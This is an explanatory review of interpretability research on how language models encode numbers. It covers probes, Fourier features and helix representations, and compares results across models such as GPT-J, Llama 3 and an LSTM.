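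An R² of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of 30% of the standard deviation of the years, which is much too large to give the exact year. Heinzerling and Inui also tested other properties, including population and latitude, and all had an R² of at least 0.79 except elevation, at 0.43. They call these representations monotonic, meaning that the value rises steadily along a direction but not necessarily in equal steps. They also found most of the information in two to six dimensions, so a single line would miss some of it.

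Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, looked for a magnitude that the model has to compute. They gave the model sequences of numbers below 1,000 in which each number is at most 9 above or below the previous one, apart from an occasional larger jump. Partway through, the steps between numbers begin to repeat in the same order. To predict the 30th number, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the 29th.

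They describe the model's performance as strong, with an average error of 4.27 and an R² of 0.9958. But the steps average about 5 in size, so repeating the 29th number would give an average error of about 5. If the sequences start anywhere between 0 and 999, repeating it would also give an R² of about 0.9996, higher than the model's.

Chowdhury and colleagues then trained linear regression probes on 4,500 sequences. One probe predicted the 29th number from the hidden state at that number's position. Its R² was close to 1 in the early layers and declined with depth. The length of the numbers explains little of the high R², because the model has a single token for each number and the digit count would give an R² of only about 0.27.

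Memorisation is the more likely problem. Almost every number in the test sequences had also appeared in training, so a probe with 4,096 weights could have learned a separate value for each token. Excluding the test numbers from training, as Kadlčík and colleagues did, would show whether it had.

The other probe predicted the step the model needs, using the hidden state at the number where that step ends. This is better evidence because no single token reveals the step, so the model has to combine two numbers to get it. R² rose sharply after layer 7 and settled above 0.8.

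The control probes did much worse, with a negative R² for the step. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these controls as using shuffled labels in a figure caption, but in the main text they say each control probe reads its target from the other probe's position. Shuffled labels fit the results better. The numbers at the two positions are 409 and 450 in their example sequence, so a probe reading the earlier number should predict the later one fairly well, but the control for the 29th number did poorly.

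At an R² of 0.8, the typical error is about 2.5, and rounding would give the exact step only about one time in six. But this probe was trained on 4,500 examples and has 4,096 weights, so the factor n/(n − p) is about 11. By that estimate, a probe with unlimited training data would reach an R² of about 0.98 and get the exact step about half the time.

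## In what shape do language models store numbers?

A linear probe can read a number's size from the hidden states to within a few per cent. Models often handle numbers exactly, so their hidden states must contain something more precise, and the models' mistakes suggest that they represent each digit separately. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct total is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors changed only one digit of the answer, and often not the units digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of errors on sums of 15 numbers.

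Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit. The model chose wrongly for 6% of pairs when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. A model that compared noisy estimates of size would often be wrong about 121 and 122 but rarely about 121 and 921. Each of these numbers is a single token, so any information about its digits must come from the vector the model has learned for that token.

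### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva trained circular probes to read the digits of numbers up to 2,000 from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each digit had its own probe, and a number counted as correct only if every digit was right. In base 10, the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. At Mistral's best layer, the probes read all 200 test numbers correctly. In other bases, accuracy was mostly below 0.2. It was highest in base 5, possibly because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit, but still far lower than in base 10.

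Differences in how hard each base is for a probe do not explain the gap. In base b, neighbouring digits are 360/b degrees apart, so the probe's angle can be off by up to 180/b degrees without giving the wrong digit. This tolerance is 18 degrees in base 10 and still about 13 degrees in base 14. Numbers up to 2,000 have as many as four digits in base 10 but at most three in base 14, so the probes have fewer digits to get right in base 14. The hidden states therefore encode decimal digits in particular.

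In base 2000, where each number is a single digit, accuracy was below 1%. The tolerance there is only 0.09 degrees, so this result shows that the probe found no circle that gives the entire value precisely. The numbers could still lie roughly in order along a curve, as they do in some of Levy and Geva's plots. Along the two directions of greatest variance in layer 2 of Llama 3, the numbers from 0 to 99 form one half-circle and the larger numbers form another, both in order of size.

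Levy and Geva also trained what they call linear probes, which showed similar trends but predicted the numbers less accurately than the circular probes. They don't say whether these were regressions or classifiers, but regression is more likely, because a linear classifier with enough training data should do at least as well as a circular probe. Levy and Geva call the digit circles nonlinear representations, although the circular probe is a linear classifier.

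Without any training on words, the circular probes also read 69% of the written-out numbers from "zero" to "fifty" at layer 14, their best layer.

### Waves that repeat

Going once around the units circle takes ten numbers, so each coordinate of the circle rises and falls in a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Fourier analysis can find such waves without assuming decimal digits. It takes one coordinate of the number embeddings, lists its values for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and rewrites the list as a sum of waves

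cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

with different periods T. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries information only about the units digit. A wave with a period of 520 hardly changes between 107 and 108, but it separates 108 from 300.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this analysis to GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2-XL has a single token for each number up to 520. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in its embeddings, and similar periods stood out in other pre-trained models. Zhou and colleagues call these waves Fourier features.

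The peaks fit the digit probes well, because any pattern that depends only on the units digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. For the same reason, peaks at these periods do not prove that the digits lie on a circle. If each of the ten digits had its own unrelated direction, there would be peaks at all five periods. The lack of a peak at 3.33 suggests that the digits have some arrangement, but the peaks alone do not show which one.

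Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP module by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much that module raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. For 15 + 93, some modules raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number, for instance all even numbers when dividing by 2.

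To test whether the model needs both the slower and the faster waves in these scores, they split the waves at a period of about 10 and removed one group or the other.

| Part of each layer | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct units digit. Without fast waves from attention, its answers were off by less than 6. The model can therefore get either the size or the units digit wrong while getting the other right, as one would expect if the residual stream carries them as separate features.

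The fast waves come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, the peaks did not appear. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and many of its errors were off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but 100% when given pre-trained embeddings that stayed fixed during training.

### The helix and the number 47

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line and several circles in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, the position of these numbers along the direction of greatest variance was close to a straight-line function of their value. Fourier analysis also found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the hidden state of a number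 a as

h(a) = c·a + Σ [p_T cos(2πa/T) + q_T sin(2πa/T)], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here c and all the p_T and q_T are vectors, which Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated by linear regression. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, because the hidden state moves around a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, the hidden state moves around four circles at different speeds and along one line. They call this a generalized helix.

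To encode 47, calculate its angle on each circle, 360 × 47/T degrees, and drop the full turns:

| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° |
| 48 | 48 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 172.8° |
| 57 | 57 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 205.2° |

The cosine and sine of each angle give the nine numbers that multiply the vectors in the formula. For 47 they are

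47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19.

The period-10 circle gives the units digit of 47, which is 7. The period-2 and period-5 circles together give the same information, since 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The line and the period-100 circle distinguish 47 from 57, which have the same position on each of the other three circles.

A linear regression probe trained on the number itself needs a weighted sum that cancels the waves and keeps the first term. Such a sum exists as long as c is not a linear combination of the other vectors, so the probe would read 47 exactly on a perfect helix. Noise along the line limits its accuracy, because 47 and 48 are only one step apart there.

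Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. These numbers have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the typical error is about 1.6, and rounding would give the exact number only about a quarter of the time. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were right, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The R² is probably too high, because they used 50 dimensions to fit 100 numbers.

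The period-10 circle can compensate for the noise in the line. Suppose the line gives 45.4 for 47, a typical error. Rounding gives 45. But if the circle gives a units digit of 7, the number must be 47, because no other number ending in 7 is within 5 of 45.4. The line then needs to be accurate only to within 5 instead of 0.5. With normally distributed errors of the size measured in GPT-J, it would be that accurate in 99.8% of cases. The angle on the circle can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit.

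*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a similar explanation for the small circles. In principle, a period-100 circle alone can distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbours on it are so close together that a model may need the period-2 circle to tell 17 from 16 and 18. Goodfire calls the question open. Levy and Geva also point to noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a line, but is too small to change any of the digits if the model stores them separately.

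The helix also explains why so many errors are multiples of 10. If all four circles had the same radius, 47 would be 2.4 radii from 48 but only 0.6 radii from 57, because 47 and 57 are at the same point on three of the circles. In GPT-J, the circles tend to be larger for longer periods, which reduces this difference. Still, 74% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out a failure to carry as the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more.

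### How far the helix fits

The helix describes a limited range of numbers. GPT-J's representations break sharply at 100 along their direction of greatest variance, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The choice of periods also involved some judgement. The peak at period 2 appears in an analysis of 360 numbers but disappears with 361, although later tests supported that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because the wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

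In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) took the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at the equals sign of sums such as 8 + 5 and trained linear regression probes to predict the sine and cosine of the result for every period from 1 to 150. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sine and cosine for the first three periods depend only on the result's last digit, while those for the other three depend only on its last two digits.

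The same waves appear in questions that don't involve decimal notation. When Feucht and colleagues asked the model what month is six months after August, the hidden state in layer 18 encoded 14 on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Probes detected a circle of twelve months at the word "August", but at the end of the question they could not reliably detect one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had added 6 and 8 and begun to turn 14 into February. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning the same model on month questions sharpened its existing base-10 circles.

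Levy and Geva's circular label for the tens digit moves in steps, so all the numbers from 40 to 49 belong at 144 degrees, whereas the helix's period-100 circle moves 3.6 degrees with each number, putting 40 at 144 degrees and 49 at 176.4. A circular probe can still read the tens digit from this smooth circle if it turns every angle back by 16.2 degrees, but numbers ending in 0 or 9 are then only 1.8 degrees from the boundary with the neighbouring digit. An accuracy of 0.91 for whole numbers implies that roughly 98% of tens digits are read correctly, which on the smooth circle would require a typical error of around 1.5 degrees. Llama 3 and Mistral probably separate the tens more sharply than one smooth wave does.

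### Reading numbers the probe has never seen

Kadlčík and colleagues, who make the strongest claims about precision, decoded the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999. They compared the sinusoidal probe and its binary version with two linear regressions, one predicting the number and the other its logarithm. They tested Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate, and for nearly all of the models it came close to 100% on numbers missing from its training data. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. All four are near the ends of the range, where a probe has few training numbers on one side.

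Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that this contradicts Zhu, Dai and Sui's finding that models encode numbers linearly, but the results conflict less than that, partly because they come from different models. Zhu and colleagues studied LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, which split numbers into digits and so have no single embedding for 42. They also claimed only that a direction approximately encodes a number's logarithm, not its exact value. The sinusoidal probe shows that exact values can be read from other models' embeddings, but it is also a linear classifier.

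The comparison between the probes also puts regression at a disadvantage. Holding out a twentieth of the numbers leaves at most 950 for training, while even the smallest of these models have embeddings with about 2,000 coordinates. So Kadlčík and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, fitted regressions with more weights than training examples. The sinusoidal probe has even more weights, but its formula makes it apply the same periodic rule to all numbers, and Kadlčík and colleagues trained it with a penalty on large weights. Regression's lower accuracy therefore reflects both the shape of the embeddings and how they fitted the probes.

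OLMo 2 32B is the exception. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on its embeddings, which also show little sign of waves in plots and Fourier analysis. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require periodic embeddings. Its later layers may still convert the embeddings into waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, after GPT-J's first layer, the helix captured much more of the information the model uses than it did in the embeddings.

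### The same waves across models and layers

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this work from embeddings to hidden states and from bare numbers to ordinary text. Several of them had also worked on the sinusoidal probe. In that probe, a learned matrix mixes fixed waves freely, so the resulting pattern need not look like a wave at all. Their new version gives each feature a single wave:

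score(n) = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼn)·(Wh)ⱼ.

The matrix W turns the hidden state h into a list of features. For each feature j, the probe learns a strength aⱼ, a starting angle φⱼ and a frequency fⱼ. If this parametric probe reads unseen numbers correctly, that is stronger evidence that the model stores numbers as waves, because the probe has fewer ways to succeed without them.

In a comparison of eight models, numbers with similar embeddings in one model tended to have similar embeddings in the others, much more consistently than random tokens did. The Phi models agreed least with the others. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. The cutoff of 63 was chosen because it was the largest with perfect agreement, which makes the result look stronger, but chance cannot explain it. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 500 possible frequencies, so two random sets of 63 would share only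 about eight.

To study the hidden states, Štefánik and colleagues collected about 700,000 texts containing numbers, including recipes, medical codes, legal dates and maths problems. They trained probes on six models and tested the probes on numbers that were not in the training data. The sinusoidal probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and most of the results below 80% came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on one middle layer also worked on the others. A probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the missing layer, except when that was the first or last layer.

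This agreement between layers is less surprising than the agreement between models, because the residual stream can carry a number's waves unchanged through layers that do nothing with them. Štefánik and colleagues attribute most of the consistency to this.

How well a probe worked depended heavily on its training text. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text could also read numbers in artificial maths prompts, but probes trained on the maths prompts did much worse on ordinary text. A probe trained on nearly identical prompts can rely on directions that are stable across those prompts but vary with the topic or wording in other text. Sun and colleagues' circular probe lost accuracy in a similar way on steps that Gemma wrote in its own words. When a probe trained on a template fails on prose, the information may still be present in a form that a better-trained probe could read.

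Štefánik and colleagues also looked at numbers that take up several tokens. In 471798, for example, they tested whether the hidden state at the second token, 798, also contains 471. A sinusoidal probe read the preceding token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five positions back.

They compared this with the tuned lens, a general tool for interpreting hidden states. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a linear map plus a constant to approximate the model's final hidden state from the current one, then applies the unembedding. It recovered earlier number pieces only half the time, and never from more than two tokens back. These results alone would suggest that the model mostly discards those pieces.

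Štefánik and colleagues attribute the difference to the sinusoidal shape of the numbers, but the two tools were also trained to do different things. The tuned lens was trained to predict the model's next output, so information about earlier tokens helps it only when that information affects the prediction. The sinusoidal probe was trained to find the earlier token. A linear classifier trained on the same label would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the sinusoidal shape.

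The claim that these representations are universal is based on only three families of models, all trained mainly on English. The study also leaves out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excludes OLMo 2 32B, the one model known not to fit the pattern.

### Can size and digits share one hidden state?

A helix with four periods takes up at most nine of a hidden state's thousands of dimensions, so a model has room to store both a number's rough size and its exact digits. At least one model, Mistral-7B, appears to store both. The line that Zhu and colleagues found and the digit circles that Levy and Geva found both come from its hidden state at a number's last token.

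Together, the two kinds of information can identify a number that neither gives alone. Suppose the number is 798 and the line gives 780. If a period-100 circle shows that the last two digits are about 96, the number must be near 796. If a period-10 circle then gives a units digit of 8, the number must be 798. Here the line can be off by up to 50, and each circle only has to be accurate to within 18 degrees. Regression can therefore score low while circular probes score high, because regression on the value measures only the line's estimate.

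A simpler possibility is that the line is a by-product of the digits. As the previous section showed, a regression can estimate size well by adding up a contribution from each digit if every digit has its own direction. This would not work if each digit were stored only on a perfect circle. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the best regression on the whole number would then reach an R² of only 0.63, the same as on a single circle. The nearly straight line in GPT-J must therefore come from something besides such circles, at least for the numbers from 0 to 99. The evidence for Mistral is weaker because number length accounts for so much of Zhu and colleagues' R².

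The line also seems to contribute little to addition in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state of a number with simplified versions and measured how much each one raised the score of the correct answer. The original hidden state raised it by 8.34, the full helix by 7.21, and the four circles without the line by 6.83. The period-100 circle can indicate a number's rough size by itself, which would explain why the line contributes so little.

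For other tasks, even the full helix doesn't fully capture how the model represents numbers. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine directions of greatest variance, a fit of the same size that assumes no particular shape, raised it by 6.65. The helix also fell short on division by 5 and on a simple equation. Levy and Geva likewise allow for several overlapping representations of the same number.

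The combination of a line and circles also does not explain why linear regression failed on Gemma's sums. Sun and colleagues used the hundreds digit as the label, which gives the rough size of a three-digit sum. If the hidden state at the equals sign had encoded the sum's size along a line, with a typical error of 20, regression should have found the right digit about 84% of the time. Either the training set was too small for regression to find that line, or the hidden state did not contain one. The second explanation is plausible because Gemma needs only the first digit at the equals sign.

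## Can a periodic pattern be present and still be unreadable to a linear probe?

Much of the evidence that language models store numbers as waves starts with peaks in a Fourier spectrum. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of nine pretrained language models, four of which are not ordinary transformers, and in two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. They also counted how often each number occurs in a large collection of web text, and the spectrum of these counts had the same peaks. How often a number occurs is a very poor guide to its last digit, so a peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a probe can read the units digit.

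### What a spike measures

Take the embeddings e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on up to e(N − 1), where N is 1,000 for the Llama 3 tokeniser. For a period T, the Fourier transform multiplies each embedding by a wave that repeats every T numbers and adds up the results:

F = (1/√N) Σ e(n)·[cos(2πn/T) − i·sin(2πn/T)].

The imaginary unit i only keeps the cosine and sine sums separate. F has one entry for each coordinate of the embedding, and the sum of their squared magnitudes is the power at period T. If a coordinate is higher for numbers ending in 7 than for numbers ending in 2, the contributions at period 10 add up and the power is large. A spike is power that clearly exceeds the power at neighbouring periods, here about 9.9 and 10.1.

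A pattern that repeats every ten numbers can also contain shorter waves, so Fu and colleagues add up the power at all the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T and call the total Φ_T. This total has a simple geometric meaning. Average the embeddings of all numbers ending in 0, then of all numbers ending in 1, and so on, which gives ten class means. Then

Φ₁₀/N = the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean.

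This quantity is the between-class scatter. The power at all other periods likewise adds up to the within-class scatter, the average squared distance between an embedding and its class mean. Φ₁₀ therefore measures how far apart the classes are on average, but not whether they overlap.

### Ten clusters or one long line

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about the gap between power and readability. It has two parts:

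- If Φ_T = 0, no linear classifier can predict n mod T better than chance.
- For any T of at least 2, any amount of power C and any margin ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C on which no linear classifier is more accurate than 1/T + ε.

The claim about zero power is slightly too strong. When Φ_T is zero, all class means coincide, but the classes can still differ in spread. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at −1, 0, 1 and 0 on a line. The positions of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average zero, so Φ₂ = 0. Yet a rule that calls everything above 0.5 even and everything else odd is right for three of the four. Fu and colleagues use logistic regression, which would not find this rule, because its training loss is lowest with all weights at zero when the classes have equal sizes and equal means. The claim therefore holds for their probe when it is fitted to the whole set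 of numbers, but not for every linear classifier.

To prove that power is not enough, they place the numbers on a line. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the units digit and m counts the full tens, and let

e(n) = A·r + B·m.

With A = 5, a small and a large value of B give very different arrangements:

| Number | r | m | Position if B = 0.03 | Position if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
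| 46 | 6 | 4 | 30.12 | 154 |
| 47 | 7 | 4 | 35.12 | 159 |
| 48 | 8 | 4 | 40.12 | 164 |
| 57 | 7 | 5 | 35.15 | 190 |
| 947 | 7 | 94 | 37.82 | 2,949 |

If B = 0.03, all hundred numbers ending in 7 fall between 35 and 38 on the line, and those ending in 8 start at 40. The digits form ten separate clusters, and a linear classifier reads all of them correctly. If B = 31, the numbers ending in 7 spread from 35 to 3,104, mixed with numbers of every other ending. A linear classifier can assign each digit only one unbroken stretch of the line, because each of its ten scores is a linear function of position. Any long stretch contains all ten digits about equally often, so the classifier gets roughly a tenth of them right. Fu and colleagues put the best possible accuracy at 10.9%.

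The power is the same in both cases. Each class contains the same values of m, so changing B shifts all ten class means equally and neighbouring means stay 5 apart. The between-class scatter stays at 206.25 and Φ₁₀ at 206,250, but the within-class scatter grows from 0.75 to about 800,000.

Total power is a weak standard, though, because multiplying every embedding by 10 raises it a hundredfold without helping a classifier. Researchers look for a period with much more power than its neighbours. In this construction, the power at period 10 is about (10A/B)² times the power at neighbouring periods. The proof requires B to be more than 9A, which limits this factor to 1.23, too small to produce a clear peak. At B = 10A, the embedding is A·n, which places the numbers in order along a straight line at equal intervals.

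Setting A = B = 1 closes this gap and makes a number's position r + m. The peak is now a hundred times as high as its surroundings, but 47, 56 and 65 all have position 11. The numbers occupy only 109 different positions, and no two numbers at the same position share a units digit. Despite the clear peak, any probe, linear or not, can therefore read the units digit correctly for at most one number per position, or 10.9% of the numbers.

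Real embeddings have many directions, and a classifier can ignore some of them. If r varied along one direction and m along another, the size of B would not matter. The relevant quantity is therefore

λ = the largest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along any single direction.

In the example on a line, λ is 275 for the small B and about 0.0003 for the large one.

### A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text

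To see whether trained models show the same gap, Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters each on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. These included a transformer, an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), and Gated DeltaNet, which replaces most of what attention does with a running memory of fixed size. The researchers scored linear classifiers with Cohen's κ, given here as a percentage with chance at 0, and used the number frequencies as a comparison.

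| Embeddings | κ, mod 2 | κ, mod 10 | Φ₁₀ | λ for mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| LSTM | 9 | 2 | 337.4 | 0.29 |
| Number frequencies | 4 | 3 | 94.0 | 0.05 |

The transformer's κ of 85 on the units digit means that the probe was right for about 87% of the numbers. For the LSTM, the probe was right for 12%, although the LSTM had ten times as much power at period 10. The comparison slightly favours the transformer, which was trained with the newer Muon optimiser, while the LSTM was trained with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer's κ was 72, still far above the LSTM's.

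Fu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to the shape of its within-class scatter. The scatter along its widest direction is 8,569 times that along its narrowest, compared with 122 times for the transformer. Uneven scatter alone would not cause the failure, because the class means could still differ along a narrow direction, but the LSTM's low λ indicates that they do not.

The experiment shows that the LSTM's units digits are unreadable in the sense that a linear rule learned from some of its numbers does not carry over to the rest. The probes learned from 900 numbers and had to predict the other 100. Some linear classifier can still almost certainly sort all 1,000 by units digit without an error, because the embeddings have more coordinates than there are numbers.

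Nonlinear probes did no better. Fu and colleagues tried an MLP with 64 hidden neurons and a recursive feature machine. The latter is a kernel method that predicts a number's label from its similarity to the training numbers and learns which directions matter for that similarity.

| Probe | LSTM, mod 10 | Transformer, mod 10 | Transformer, mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.0 | 85.4 | 63.5 |
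| MLP | 2.5 | 83.8 | 62.5 |
| Kernel | 2.7 | 90.0 | 65.4 |

The LSTM's embeddings may contain information about the units digit even though the probes failed to read it. The mod 5 scores show that probes can miss information that is present. A number's units digit determines its remainder when divided by 5. The linear classifier for the units digit was right 87% of the time, so merging its answers (3 with 8, 4 with 9 and so on) would give the remainder at least as often. Yet all three probes trained directly on mod 5 were right for only 70–72% of numbers. A linear classifier may be unable to put 3 and 8 in one class because they lie opposite each other on a period-10 circle. The MLP and kernel probes can express such a rule, but they did not learn it from 900 examples. They could have failed on the LSTM for the same reason.

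### Where readable digits come from

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and the Muon optimiser but changed what the model could learn from its training text. In some runs they restricted which tokens the model could see together, and in others they replaced the numbers.

| Training condition | κ, mod 2 | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.1 | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 94.1 | 77.2 |
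| One number visible at a time | 85.9 | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 93.5 | 72.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 71.7 | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents, in order | 70.7 | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | −5.9 | 1.2 |

The Fourier spectra of all these models were nearly identical. In the run with random draws, the model could learn only how often each number appeared, and this was enough to produce the spikes. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembles the spectrum of these number counts, so Fu and colleagues suspect that its embeddings captured little else about numbers.

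Frequency alone is not enough to make digits readable. A model that sees one number at a time can learn only from the surrounding words, and it reached a κ of 45. Words carry some information about last digits, for instance because many prices end in 9. A model trained with numbers from other documents sees realistic sequences of numbers among unrelated words, and it reached a κ of 29. Neither model came close to the one trained on the original text.

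Architecture also affects κ. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections raised κ to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. These connections add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, reached 77 with Muon and 80 with AdamW, so Muon is not always better. Two classical methods that build word vectors from neighbouring words, word2vec and PPMI, reached 29 and 27 on the same text.

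Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the transformers to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one that had been trained on the original text learned much faster than the one that had been trained on random draws. This fits the idea that readable digits help with arithmetic, but random draws also remove everything else that text teaches about numbers, so the comparison cannot show whether readable digits caused the difference.

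Remainders other than those for 2, 5 and 10 were much harder to read. For mod 4, the transformer's κ was 35, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial. But a probe that detects only whether a number is odd or even would score 33, because that rules out two of the four remainders. For mod 3, 7 and 9, κ was below zero, so the probes did worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the embeddings most similar to that of 47 belong to numbers such as 37, 57 and 147, and adding or subtracting 10 or 100 always changes the remainder mod 3, 7 and 9. A probe that generalises from similar numbers will therefore tend to pick a wrong remainder.

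### Models trained only on addition

Transformers can learn readable digits without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on sums. When the numbers had up to nine digits, κ for mod 2, 5 and 10 was between 99.7 and 100 with both optimisers. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, κ for mod 10 was between −5 and 0.3 in all four runs. Circular probes showed the same contrast, reading the units digit with 84% accuracy after nine-digit training and 11% after three-digit training. The 84% is lower than the linear classifier's score because a circular probe must fit all ten digits into one plane.

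Fu and colleagues explain the difference by how the tokeniser splits long numbers. Take 471,798 + 350,405, with three digits per token. The last tokens add up to 1,203, so the model must output 203 and carry 1. In general, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

The model therefore has to work with remainders at every position. It also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so training it to output the right remainder directly shapes the number embeddings. A sum below 1,000 fits in one token and never wraps around, so the task gives no reason to use remainders rather than any other encoding.

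In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues separated the tokeniser's effect from the length of the numbers by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 became readable with three digits per token, but not with a tokeniser that gave most six-digit numbers a single token.

In one of the three-digit runs, the model only memorised its training sums for a long period, then suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. Yet κ for the units digit of its embeddings was −4.8. A model can therefore learn to add even when a linear classifier cannot read units digits from its embeddings, although its later layers may still compute those digits.

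The base also affects which remainders a linear probe can read. In a model trained on six-digit addition in base 15, linear classifiers could read remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 perfectly, but in one trained in base 16 they performed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a model can split a remainder mod 10 into remainders mod 2 and mod 5, whereas 16 = 2⁴ allows no such split. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation. Base 14 (2 × 7) and base 9 (3²) would be natural further tests.

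### Large pretrained models

In the pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed, the spikes and the readable digits do go together. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of eight such models, including these five:

| Model | Parameters | Mod 2 | Mod 10 | Mod 4 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
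| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

The 300-million-parameter transformer trained for the experiments scores lower on the units digit than GPT-2, so its κ of 85 was not due to its size. Remainders mod 3 and mod 7 tend to become readable in larger or newer models, but not in strict order of size.

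Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL, for inferring from spectra that models had learned modular structure. This inference is unreliable in general, but its conclusion holds for GPT-2-XL, since κ for the units digit is 99.4. Zhou and colleagues had also removed waves from the model's computations and observed specific errors, evidence that a spectrum alone cannot provide.

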